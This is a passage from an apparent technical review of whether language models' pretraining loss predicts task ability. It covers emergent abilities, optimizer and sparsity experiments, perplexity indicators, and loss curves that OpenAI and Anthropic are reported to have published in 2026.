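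In reply, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability of the correct option, also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (lower is better). Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that some emergent abilities of LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared under this measure. In Du and colleagues' models, the Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that the improvement was not meaningful. On a four-option test with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the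 model has stopped favouring one option. Du and colleagues suspect that the same applies to the LaMDA result, where they calculate that only the largest model did better than guessing.

Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence is strong for answers that require many correct tokens, where a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero. They don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities, but they say that some of the claimed ones seem to be artefacts. Du and colleagues' evidence is strong for examination questions, where a continuous measure was flat too. They report no such check for GSM8K, so errors multiplying over many steps could still explain the flat part of that curve.

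Even for MMLU, it is unclear what the models learned at the threshold. Du and colleagues describe the options as A, B, C and D, so their models may have been learning to use the letters rather than learning the subject matter. RACE is evidence against this if its format was as similar as they say. But Gu and colleagues show that format can matter this much, since Pythia-1B scored 26.5% on MMLU with letters, close to chance, and 31.1% with full text. A continuous measure computed on letters could stay flat even when the model's probabilities for the answer texts are already informative, which is one reason to measure loss on the answer text.

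### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

In later experiments, scores also depended on randomness in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They trained models of each size with 200 random seeds (starting points for the random choices made in training). At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would see a sudden jump wherever one model failed and the next larger one succeeded.

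Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, and the two groups remained. Because this measure is continuous, the split wasn't an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. There was also a minimum size, since no single-layer model managed the 40-digit sums, but it was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded.

They found a similar split on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, replaced its final layers with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the 80 runs scored near 0%, below chance, because they didn't produce a valid option. With 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all runs performed at about chance or better. The loss on MMLU answers also fell into separate groups, but the training loss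 formed a single smooth cluster, so it would not have revealed which runs had failed. These were damaged models relearning a format, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary pretraining runs split in this way.

This is a serious problem for proxy models. Suppose two corpora are equally good, and a small model trained on either has a 50% chance of acquiring some ability. If a developer trains one model on each, there is a 50% chance that exactly one model acquires the ability, making its corpus look far better. A larger test set wouldn't help, since the two models really do differ. The developer would have to train more models on each corpus to see that the corpora are equally good.

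A change inside the model can account for some of these jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Some seeds never learned the task at the smaller sizes, while all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, they recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence of an abrupt change that doesn't depend on the metric, but each task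 was a single prompt, which is much narrower than a benchmark.

Grammar shows a similar but less abrupt pattern. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. For most kinds of grammar, the gap widened while accuracy rose. Different kinds improved at different times, while the training loss on web text fell smoothly throughout. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes models that swing between different ways of generalizing during pretraining. The swings remained when the researchers used probabilities instead of accuracy, although scores on ten common datasets were stable.

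Recent reviews reject the view that emergence is always an artefact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and leaves open which jumps reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, would require evidence of such a change, and note that most of Wei's 137 examples have never been tested for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that averaging scores on easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold, and recommends checking each group separately.

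The order in which models acquire skills may be easier to predict than when they acquire them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) counts a skill as acquired once a model's score passes 0.5, and finds an average rank correlation of 0.86 between the orders in which two models acquired their skills. The correlation drops to 0.53 when the threshold is half of each model's best score, so the agreement depends partly on how acquisition is defined. If the order holds, a developer can choose tasks that models of the proxy's size usually learn, but those tasks may not be the ones that matter for the target model.

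## Controlled training experiments in which loss and ability part

If general-corpus loss determined task performance, two models with the same loss would perform equally well however they were trained. Researchers can test this by training models that differ in one respect, such as the training method, and comparing both their losses and their task results. These experiments are better evidence about causes than comparisons of finished models from different developers, which differ in many ways at once. Most of these experiments measure task performance after fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of a task.

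### Equal loss on an artificial language

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, ran an early experiment of this kind on artificial text. They generated sentences from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building each sentence as a tree by choosing at random among the allowed branches. They trained masked language models, which fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate the true probability of every hidden word, and therefore the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196.

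The tasks were to identify symbols at particular positions in the tree behind a sentence. For each task, Liu and colleagues froze the model and trained only a simple linear classifier on its internal representations, the numbers it computes for each word. Models with 9 to 950 million parameters all had losses between 3.204 and 3.208, but their accuracy on one task ranged from about 42% to 50%, with larger models doing better. Accuracy also kept rising during a training run after the loss had levelled off.

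The training method mattered too. For one comparison, the researchers added a second training objective that was meant to spoil the model's usefulness for other tasks without changing its predictions. They also evaluated an imaginary model, a lookup table whose internal representation is just the list of correct probabilities. The trained models in this comparison have 235 million parameters:

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
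|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table's loss is exactly at the floor, yet it has the worst accuracy of the three models. Lower loss therefore does not reliably mean higher accuracy here, even if the 0.002 gap between the standard model (0.008 above the floor) and the spoiled model (0.010 above) is not negligible so close to the floor. Loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, and many different internal computations can produce the same probabilities. Performance on a new task depends on those computations, and a representation that reflects the structure of the sentence is more useful for it than one that contains only the answers to the old task.

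### Flatness of the loss surface

Liu and colleagues found a quantity that did separate models with equal loss. Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every position is one setting of the model's parameters. Training moves downhill. Some low points lie in narrow ravines, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply, and others lie on broad, flat ground. A standard measure of steepness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every parameter (the Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives). If someone adds random noise with variance σ² to each parameter of a model at a low point, the loss rises on average by about

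½ × σ² × trace

The trace was 8.0 for the model with standard training and 19.3 for the one with the spoiling objective, so the same noise would damage the second model about 2.4 times as much. On a third task, the first model's accuracy was 55.7% and the second's was 50.2%. The pattern also held as models grew from 9 million to 950 million parameters. The trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%, while the loss hardly changed.

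Ordinary training tends to find flat regions of the loss surface even when it isn't designed to. Even a perfect model can't predict every word with certainty, so each batch of text still pushes its parameters slightly in some random direction. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a basic training method with very small steps, these pushes gradually move the parameters towards the flatter of the settings that share the lowest loss. That would explain why accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

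It is less clear why flat models should do better on new tasks. The paper has a proof only for a toy language of matching brackets. A model can fill in a missing bracket by counting the opening and closing brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both methods reach a loss of zero. The second method requires many positive and negative contributions to cancel, which makes the loss surface steep. Counting is the flattest solution, and it is also what the new task requires.

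The effect was smaller on real text. Liu and colleagues trained models with 330 million parameters on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, with and without two common forms of regularization, dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random, and weight decay keeps parameters small. For a third model, they replaced both with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for flat regions of the loss surface. The last three columns give accuracy on QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another).

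| Training | Loss | Trace | QNLI | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 24.6 | 84.4% | 90.8% | 62.9% |
| Without them | 1.85 | 34.9 | 83.0% | 89.5% | 60.2% |
| Without them, sharpness-aware | 1.89 | 22.2 | 84.4% | 90.1% | 62.5% |

The third model has the highest loss but beats the second on all three tasks, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Differences of that size could matter to a developer choosing between two settings, but they are much smaller than the 7-point gaps on the artificial language. The experiments with artificial text also depend on models that have almost reached the lowest possible loss, and a small model trained on web text is usually far from it. Flatness isn't a universal test of quality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge earlier work showing that artificially rescaling a network can make it look steep even though it still generalizes well.

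### Choosing an optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its parameters. Developers usually choose the optimizer and its settings by comparing pretraining loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues compared this approach with strategies that favour flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Some of these strategies did so explicitly, and others through choices such as a large learning rate (the size of each change). They judged the models by how much ability they kept after fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision to save memory. The settings with the lowest pretraining loss didn't always give the best model afterwards.

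Some of the same researchers then ran a much larger experiment on the choice between two optimizers, which many developers now face. AdamW has long been the standard for language models, but the newer Muon reaches a given pretraining loss faster. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 to 600 million parameters on between 150 million and 154 billion tokens of web text. They tuned each optimizer's settings separately for a fair comparison. The experiment took nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on two sets of mathematics problems, one of general instructions and one of texts about music.

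Fine-tuning teaches a model a new task but makes it forget some of what it knew, and a higher learning rate increases both effects. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model many times at different learning rates and measured its loss on the new task and on the original web text. They kept the results that no other run beat on both losses. These results form a curve of the best available trade-offs between learning and forgetting. One optimizer is better than another if its curve lies lower.

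Models pretrained with Muon had lower pretraining loss than those pretrained with AdamW at every amount of data. With 60 million parameters and 2.4 billion pretraining tokens, the Muon models also did better after fine-tuning on StackMathQA, one of the mathematics sets. With more pretraining data the order reversed, and the AdamW models learned the task better and forgot less. The reversal came earlier in larger models, at 320 training tokens per parameter (about 9.6 billion tokens) for 30 million parameters and at 10 per parameter (6 billion tokens) for 600 million. The crossing point differed between fine-tuning sets, but it also came earlier in larger models on the other sets.

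Better measurement of the small model would not solve the problem this creates. Suppose a developer trains at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and plans to fine-tune on StackMathQA. By these figures, Muon gives the better fine-tuned result in a proxy with 30 million parameters, but AdamW does in a target with 600 million. A developer who fine-tuned the proxy and compared the results would therefore choose the wrong optimizer for the target.

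Li and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of how easily fine-tuning upsets a prediction. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Their margin-to-spread ratio is

(score of the right token − average score of the wrong tokens) ÷ standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores

A high ratio means that the right token scores well above the rest. They prove a lower bound on the average share of wrong tokens that still score below the right one when random noise disturbs all the scores. If the noise is as large as the spread of the wrong scores, the bound is 75% for a ratio of 3 and 89% for a ratio of 5. In their language models, Muon had the higher ratio when pretraining data was scarce and AdamW did when data was plentiful, which matches the reversal. They also prove that plain gradient descent's ratio improves relative to Muon's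 as the data grows, but only for a simple one-matrix memory after a single training step. The agreement between ratio and outcome is suggestive but doesn't establish that the ratio causes the reversal.

Only the optimizer and its settings differ between the two groups, so the experiment is strong evidence that choosing an optimizer by pretraining loss can lead to the wrong choice. However, the outcome was also measured as a pair of losses, and a lower loss on mathematics texts after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean that a model solves more problems.

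### Adding experts to a model

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, where an ordinary model has one. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, so the model can have many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. If k of E experts are active, the sparsity is 1 − k ÷ E. A layer that uses 2 of 8 experts has a sparsity of 75%, and one that uses 2 of 256 has 99.2%.

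In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained a family of mixture-of-experts models with 16 layers and 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens, about a third of them web text and most of the rest mathematics and scientific writing. They then tested the models on TriviaQA, HellaSwag and two mathematics tests, GSM8K and its variant GSM-Plus.

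Adding experts while keeping everything else the same steadily lowered loss on both the training text and held-out text, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag improved too. Performance on the mathematics tests improved up to a point and then got worse, even though the general loss was still falling. All-or-nothing scoring can't account for the decline, because the models' loss on the reference answers also fell and then rose. The decline also isn't overfitting in the usual sense, since the models continued to improve on held-out text from the corpus.

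In models with more parameters active per token, the turning point came at a lower general loss and the best mathematics result was better. At the same training loss, models with more active experts did better at mathematics. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, however, general loss predicted the error rate almost regardless of sparsity.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that memory for facts benefits from as many parameters as possible, while reasoning also needs enough data per parameter. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all the experts. For this corpus, that means a model with about 6 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are active for any token. Because all the models saw the same number of tokens, those with more parameters had fewer tokens for each one, so it is hard to tell whether the models past the peak had too little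 data or too many experts.

The researchers found that neither reinforcement learning on the finished models nor more computation when answering changed the pattern. They also varied the learning rate and the random starting values for a model design with 16 experts, 2 of them active. Changing these ordinary settings produced a similar gap between factual and mathematical performance, so a large number of experts isn't the only cause.

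Small proxy models could mislead a developer here even if the developer measured mathematics performance directly. When Nakamura and colleagues held the number of active parameters fixed at a low value, sparser models, which have more idle experts, did better on all four tests. With more active parameters, the best design for mathematics became less sparse. A developer who tested sparsity only on the smallest models would therefore choose a design that is too sparse for a larger one.

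### Fifty versions of one model

The experiments above show that loss and ability can diverge, but not how often a developer who relies on loss would choose the wrong model. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of this kind. They continued pretraining one 1-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, each with 100 billion tokens. The versions differed in their training objective, in the proportions of seven kinds of text, or in how the documents were filtered and labelled. The researchers then fine-tuned every version on three groups of tasks: commonsense questions, questions with retrieved documents, and factual questions without documents.

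Zeng and colleagues compared the fifty models in all 1,225 possible pairs, counting the model with the higher average score after fine-tuning as the better one. The table gives each indicator's decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which it correctly predicted the better model. The few-shot indicators are the pretrained model's scores on a group of tasks when its prompt includes one or five worked examples.

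| Indicator | Commonsense | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2% | 38.0% | 35.4% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans | 70.3% | 62.2% | 60.9% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57.3% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Few-shot score, with documents | 69.6% | 76.6% | 70.4% |
| Few-shot score, without documents | 43.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% |

Choosing the model with the lower ordinary perplexity was wrong in 62 to 67% of pairs, which is worse than chance. In the commonsense pairs, a developer who always chose the model with the higher perplexity would have been right about two thirds of the time. That would be a poor rule in general, because lower perplexity does go with better results when models differ in size, so the direction of the relation depends on what the developer has changed.

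The most likely reason for the reversal is the mixture of training objectives. Some versions learned only to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures. Others learned partly or wholly by span corruption, restoring short stretches of text that had been cut out. Earlier work had found that span corruption prepares models well for fine-tuning, but ordinary perplexity gives better scores to models trained only on next-token prediction. Measuring perplexity on hidden spans instead raised accuracy to between 61 and 70%, although that indicator presumably has the opposite bias.

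The 62 to 67% error rate doesn't apply to every decision about small models, because most developers train all their candidates to predict the next token and change only the data or the settings. Each model also appears in 49 pairs, so a few unusual models can affect many comparisons. Still, the result shows that choosing between models of equal size by perplexity can be worse than choosing at random.

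Few-shot scores were not always reliable indicators for their own kind of task. The few-shot commonsense score was right in only 57% of the commonsense pairs, and the score on questions without documents was right in fewer than half of the pairs in its own group. The score on questions with documents was the best single indicator for two of the three groups and nearly the best for commonsense.

Combining indicators helped somewhat. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier on all five indicators for 60% of the models and tested it on pairs of the remaining models. It was right in 73 to 75% of pairs, compared with 68 to 72% for the best few-shot score on the same splits. A classifier trained on one group of tasks worked almost as well on the others. But training it requires models whose fine-tuned scores are already known, so a developer would need to fine-tune about 30 versions before the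 classifier could save any work. It was least dependable for pairs with nearly equal results, so it was more useful for narrowing a list of candidates than for choosing between the last two.

### Differences that appear only after more training

Matching models on benchmark scores instead of loss doesn't remove the problem, because models with similar scores can still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly pretrained model into six branches and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, equal to at most 1% of the tokens the model had already seen. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing requests and general ability. But they ended up far apart after the same further training, either on preferences between answers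 or by reinforcement learning. The tests didn't involve pretraining loss.

Early training data can also have lasting effects on ability. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares versions of SmolLM-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, with and without initial training on abstract, non-language data. After fine-tuning, the versions trained on abstract data first did better on questions that require combining several facts, at every checkpoint tested over billions of language tokens. The same data gave no benefit when it came after the language training. Because the comparison matches checkpoints by the number of language tokens seen rather than by loss, it is stronger evidence that data order matters than that loss is a poor guide to ability.

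### Changes of recipe

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a given amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning, a chess model's pretraining loss predicted its final performance well. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They were pretrained on records of human chess games, fine-tuned on written-out reasoning about chess, and then trained by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where a program can check the answer. The pretraining text was entirely about the game that the puzzles test, so the average loss included no unrelated material.

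The chess models differed mainly in size and training length, as did the models of Du and colleagues, which performed about equally at equal loss. In most of the experiments where loss failed to predict task performance, the researchers had changed the optimizer, the regularization, the number of experts, or the training objective. The exceptions are Liu and colleagues' comparisons of model size and training length on artificial text, where the loss had almost reached its minimum and could fall only slightly further even if the model improved.

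Researchers tend to publish reversals because they are surprising, so these studies can't show how often loss misleads when the recipe changes. They do show that the risk is greatest where developers rely on loss most, which is in choosing between recipes that use about the same amount of compute, such as training on different corpora in DataDecide. Developers don't need a proxy model to know that a larger model trained for longer on the same data will probably be better.

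## Comparisons across many existing models

Researchers can also gather results from dozens or hundreds of existing models and check how closely task performance follows loss. This takes little compute and gives a better idea of how common the failures are, but when a model departs from the trend, it is hard to tell which of its many differences from the others is responsible.

### From loss to average error

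Samir Gadre and colleagues made an influential case for loss in 2024. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three corpora, and found that a model's error rate, averaged over many benchmarks, followed its loss along a simple curve:

error = ε − k × exp(−γ × L)

L is the loss on a validation text common to all the models. ε is the error rate that the curve approaches when loss is very high, and k and γ set how quickly the error falls as loss improves. Because perplexity is the exponential of loss, exp(−γ × L) is just perplexity raised to the power −γ, so the curve is a power law in perplexity. With constants invented for illustration (ε = 0.75, k = 4, γ = 1), it gives:

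| Loss | Perplexity | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 33 | 63% |
| 3.0 | 20 | 55% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 42% |
| 2.0 | 7 | 21% |

Each 0.5 reduction in loss multiplies the improvement over ε by about 1.65. At a loss of 1.5, these constants would give an error rate below zero, so the formula can only describe models that are still well short of a perfect score.

Gadre and colleagues used the curve to forecast the average error of two larger models from experiments that took a twentieth of the compute. Forecasting an average made this much easier. If the score on each task deviates from its trend by about 2 percentage points, for reasons peculiar to that task, the average of 17 such tasks deviates by only about 0.5. Averaging also smooths out jumps. Suppose ten tasks each jump from 25% to 75% accuracy, one at each 0.1 step in loss from 3.0 down to 2.1. A developer couldn't forecast any one jump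 from models that hadn't reached it, but the average rises by a steady 5 points for every 0.1 that the loss falls.

The choice of tasks also improved the fit. Gadre and colleagues tested 46 tasks but averaged over 17 on which a small model already scored well above chance. This is reasonable, because a task on which every model guesses adds only a constant to the average. But it means the good fit is no evidence about tasks too hard for small models. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the tasks share. If a new corpus makes models worse at every task for a given loss, the predicted average will be as far off as the predictions for individual tasks.

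Other studies support Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss perform about equally. Lourie and colleagues (2025) cite similar results from Gadre's group and from another group, which tested models on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench.

### The same tasks one at a time

An average across tasks is little use to a developer who cares about only one. Lourie and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the results Gadre's group had published, sorting each of the 46 tasks by how its score changed as loss fell.

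| Kind of trend | What happens as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | The score improves along the formula's curve |
| Noisy | The score improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat and then rises steeply |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction |
| Inverse | The score gets worse |
| Trendless | The score shows no relation to loss |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. The corpora, validation texts and benchmarks were all widely used, so Lourie and colleagues see no reason to treat this collection as unusual.

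The 39% is not the probability that loss will pick the better of two models. On a noisy or breakthrough task, a model with much lower loss will usually still score higher, although loss fails to predict its score. Loss ranks models incorrectly on the inverse tasks and on part of the range of the nonmonotonic ones. The percentage also depends on which models are in the collection. Gadre's group trained no model larger than 6.9 billion parameters, and a task on which all such models score at chance will look trendless even if larger models improve on it.

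Lourie and colleagues checked how far the shapes carry over from one project to another. Ten of the 46 tasks also appear in DataDecide, the large set of small models that Magnusson and colleagues trained to study the choice of corpus. Lourie and colleagues took 200 DataDecide checkpoints, covering five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five corpora and eight stages of training, and measured their loss on C4, the corpus of web pages. They then compared the trends with those from Gadre's models. Three of the tasks looked different:

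- On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the DataDecide models followed a clean curve, but the scores of Gadre's models changed direction. The two projects had set up the test differently, and Gadre's group used fewer answer options.
- On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the DataDecide models showed no trend, while Gadre's did.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the shape of the curve and the amount of noise were quite different.

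The DataDecide checkpoints covered too narrow a range of losses for the BoolQ trend to show. The same thing happens whenever a developer compares proxy models of equal size. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points for each unit that loss falls, and each model's score also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If two models' losses differ by 1.0, their scores differ by 20 points on average, and the model with the lower loss is almost always better. If their losses differ by 0.02, the average gap is only 0.4 points, and the model with the lower loss is better only about 56% of the time. A plot of all the models would show a strong correlation in both cases. Most published curves span a wide range of sizes, so a good fit is weak evidence that loss can guide the close decisions developers use proxies for.

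### How the validation text changes the conclusion

Lourie and colleagues show that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between corpora. They compared Gadre's models trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama, a mixture of web pages, books, program code and other sources, to see which corpus gave the better benchmark score at a given loss. They measured loss on either C4 itself or a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

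| Benchmark | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on program code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No difference | C4 looks better |
| CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

The two columns use different validation text, which changes each model's loss but not its benchmark score, so the models only move sideways on the graph. C4 contains very little program code, so the models trained on it presumably predict code badly. For example, a C4 model and a RedPajama model might both score 50% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 3.0 on C4 text, but on program code the C4 model might have a loss of 2.5 and the RedPajama model 1.5. Plotting HellaSwag score against code loss would then make C4 look like unusually good training data for HellaSwag, because the C4 model reaches the same score at a much higher loss. That difference in loss would only reflect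 the lack of code in C4.

A developer who picks the model with the lower loss would make the opposite mistake. The RedPajama model has a much lower loss on code, but it is no better at HellaSwag. The slice problem also applies to the validation set, and no neutral text would solve it. Averaging over many kinds of text makes the result depend less on any one of them, but someone still has to decide how much weight each kind gets.

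Lourie and colleagues advise developers to plot the points and check the fit before relying on a forecast from these curves, to establish that the task behaves predictably in their own setting. They also allow that the irregularities may shrink as methods improve, much as neural networks were once hard to train and no longer are. Their evidence comes from two existing collections of models, which may share unnoticed flaws.

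### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

If the step from loss to accuracy is the weak one, a developer can try to do without it. In December 2025, another group of researchers reported that accuracy can be predicted well from training compute alone. They proposed a power law for the logarithm of accuracy:

−ln(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α

C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose a model scores 30% and α is 0.2. The formula then predicts 47% with ten times the compute and 62% with a hundred times. Predicted accuracy approaches 100% but can't exceed it, which is an advantage over the curve from loss to error. The developer has to correct for guessing on a multiple-choice test, because otherwise the formula would predict scores below chance for very small models.

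The argument for the direct method is that errors accumulate over two steps. Any error in the predicted loss carries into the second curve, which has errors of its own, and where that curve is steep, a small error in loss becomes a large error in accuracy. The researchers found that their single curve extrapolated better than the two-step procedure. They tested it on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, using two data mixtures.

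The simple version of the formula applies only when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes as much compute as one with 100 million parameters trained on 200 billion, about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate, but there is no reason to expect the two to score the same. The researchers give a longer formula that covers different ratios, and another for models that get several attempts at each question. The constants are also specific to one training recipe, so someone who changes the corpus has to train a new series of models and fit the curve again.

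The smallest models must also score above chance. If every proxy model gets 0% on a mathematics test, the logarithm of its accuracy is undefined, and there is nothing to extrapolate.

So the direct method is more compatible with Lourie and colleagues' findings than it may seem. A developer scaling up a single recipe can get a smooth curve for many benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues' reversals arise when someone compares corpora. Compute can't help rank the corpora, because candidates of the same size trained on the same number of tokens have used the same amount. To get a curve for each corpus, the developer would have to train models of several sizes on it. For individual tasks that small models can't do, developers have mostly turned to a different two-step forecast, which replaces general loss with loss on the task itself.

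### Training on the test task

Finished models from different developers also differ in how much their training prepared them for the benchmark tasks, which general loss hardly reflects. In 2024 Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues named this "training on the test task". A developer might add other multiple-choice exam questions to the corpus, add thousands of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, or keep whichever data mixture gives the best benchmark scores. These practices are legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, and many developers use them, but to very different degrees.

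Training on multiple-choice exam questions can raise a model's benchmark score a lot while barely changing its average loss on general text, because such questions make up very little of that text. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different MMLU scores just because one was trained on many more of these questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models by pretraining compute rather than loss. At the same compute, newer models did clearly better than older ones on MMLU and GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task examples before testing it. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared. Much of that advantage probably came from earlier training on data relevant to these tasks, not from better pretraining overall. After fine-tuning, scores also began to rise above chance at smaller model sizes, so some of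 the apparent emergence disappeared.

Tuning every model before comparing them changes the ranking and brings it closer to the one predicted from compute alone. This removes a source of scatter unrelated to loss, which makes it easier to study whether loss predicts ability. A short period of identical tuning may also help with proxy models that score at chance because they can't use the answer format, by teaching them the format and making their differences visible.

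The remedy needs training examples for the task, which don't exist for many of the things developers care about. It also measures how good a model becomes after tuning on the task, rather than how good it is now, and Zeng and colleagues found with fifty versions of one model that the two can differ. A developer who will release the model without such tuning may want to know how good it is now. But any study that compares finished models by their raw benchmark scores, including Patel and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, could be affected by this confound unless it checks for it.

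### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves, which they had previously kept private. On November 22, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's curve and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to agree on limits to progress. On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve and a list of the proposal's drawbacks. Both companies' models are among the largest and most capable in the world, so the exchange is only indirect evidence about small ones, but it does show how changes in training after pretraining affect loss as a predictor of task performance.

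In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarises an exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan about loss. Pachocki argues that loss condenses a broad range of abilities into one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Kaplan agrees that loss is an "excellent research tool" and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They disagree about what happens after that, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the pretrained model's loss.

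Kaplan supports this with scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

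These pairs are good evidence that loss can't predict a finished model's ability unless one also knows how the model was trained after pretraining. They are much weaker evidence about pretrained models. Two products that start from the same pretrained model have the same pretraining loss, so the difference in their scores is not evidence of whether loss ranks pretrained models correctly. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Developers of small models face this problem when the proxy is a plain pretrained model and the target will go through reinforcement learning.

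Loss does considerably better among Anthropic's recent models. 机器之心 reports both numbers for seven models from 2026, four released and three internal:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
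| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

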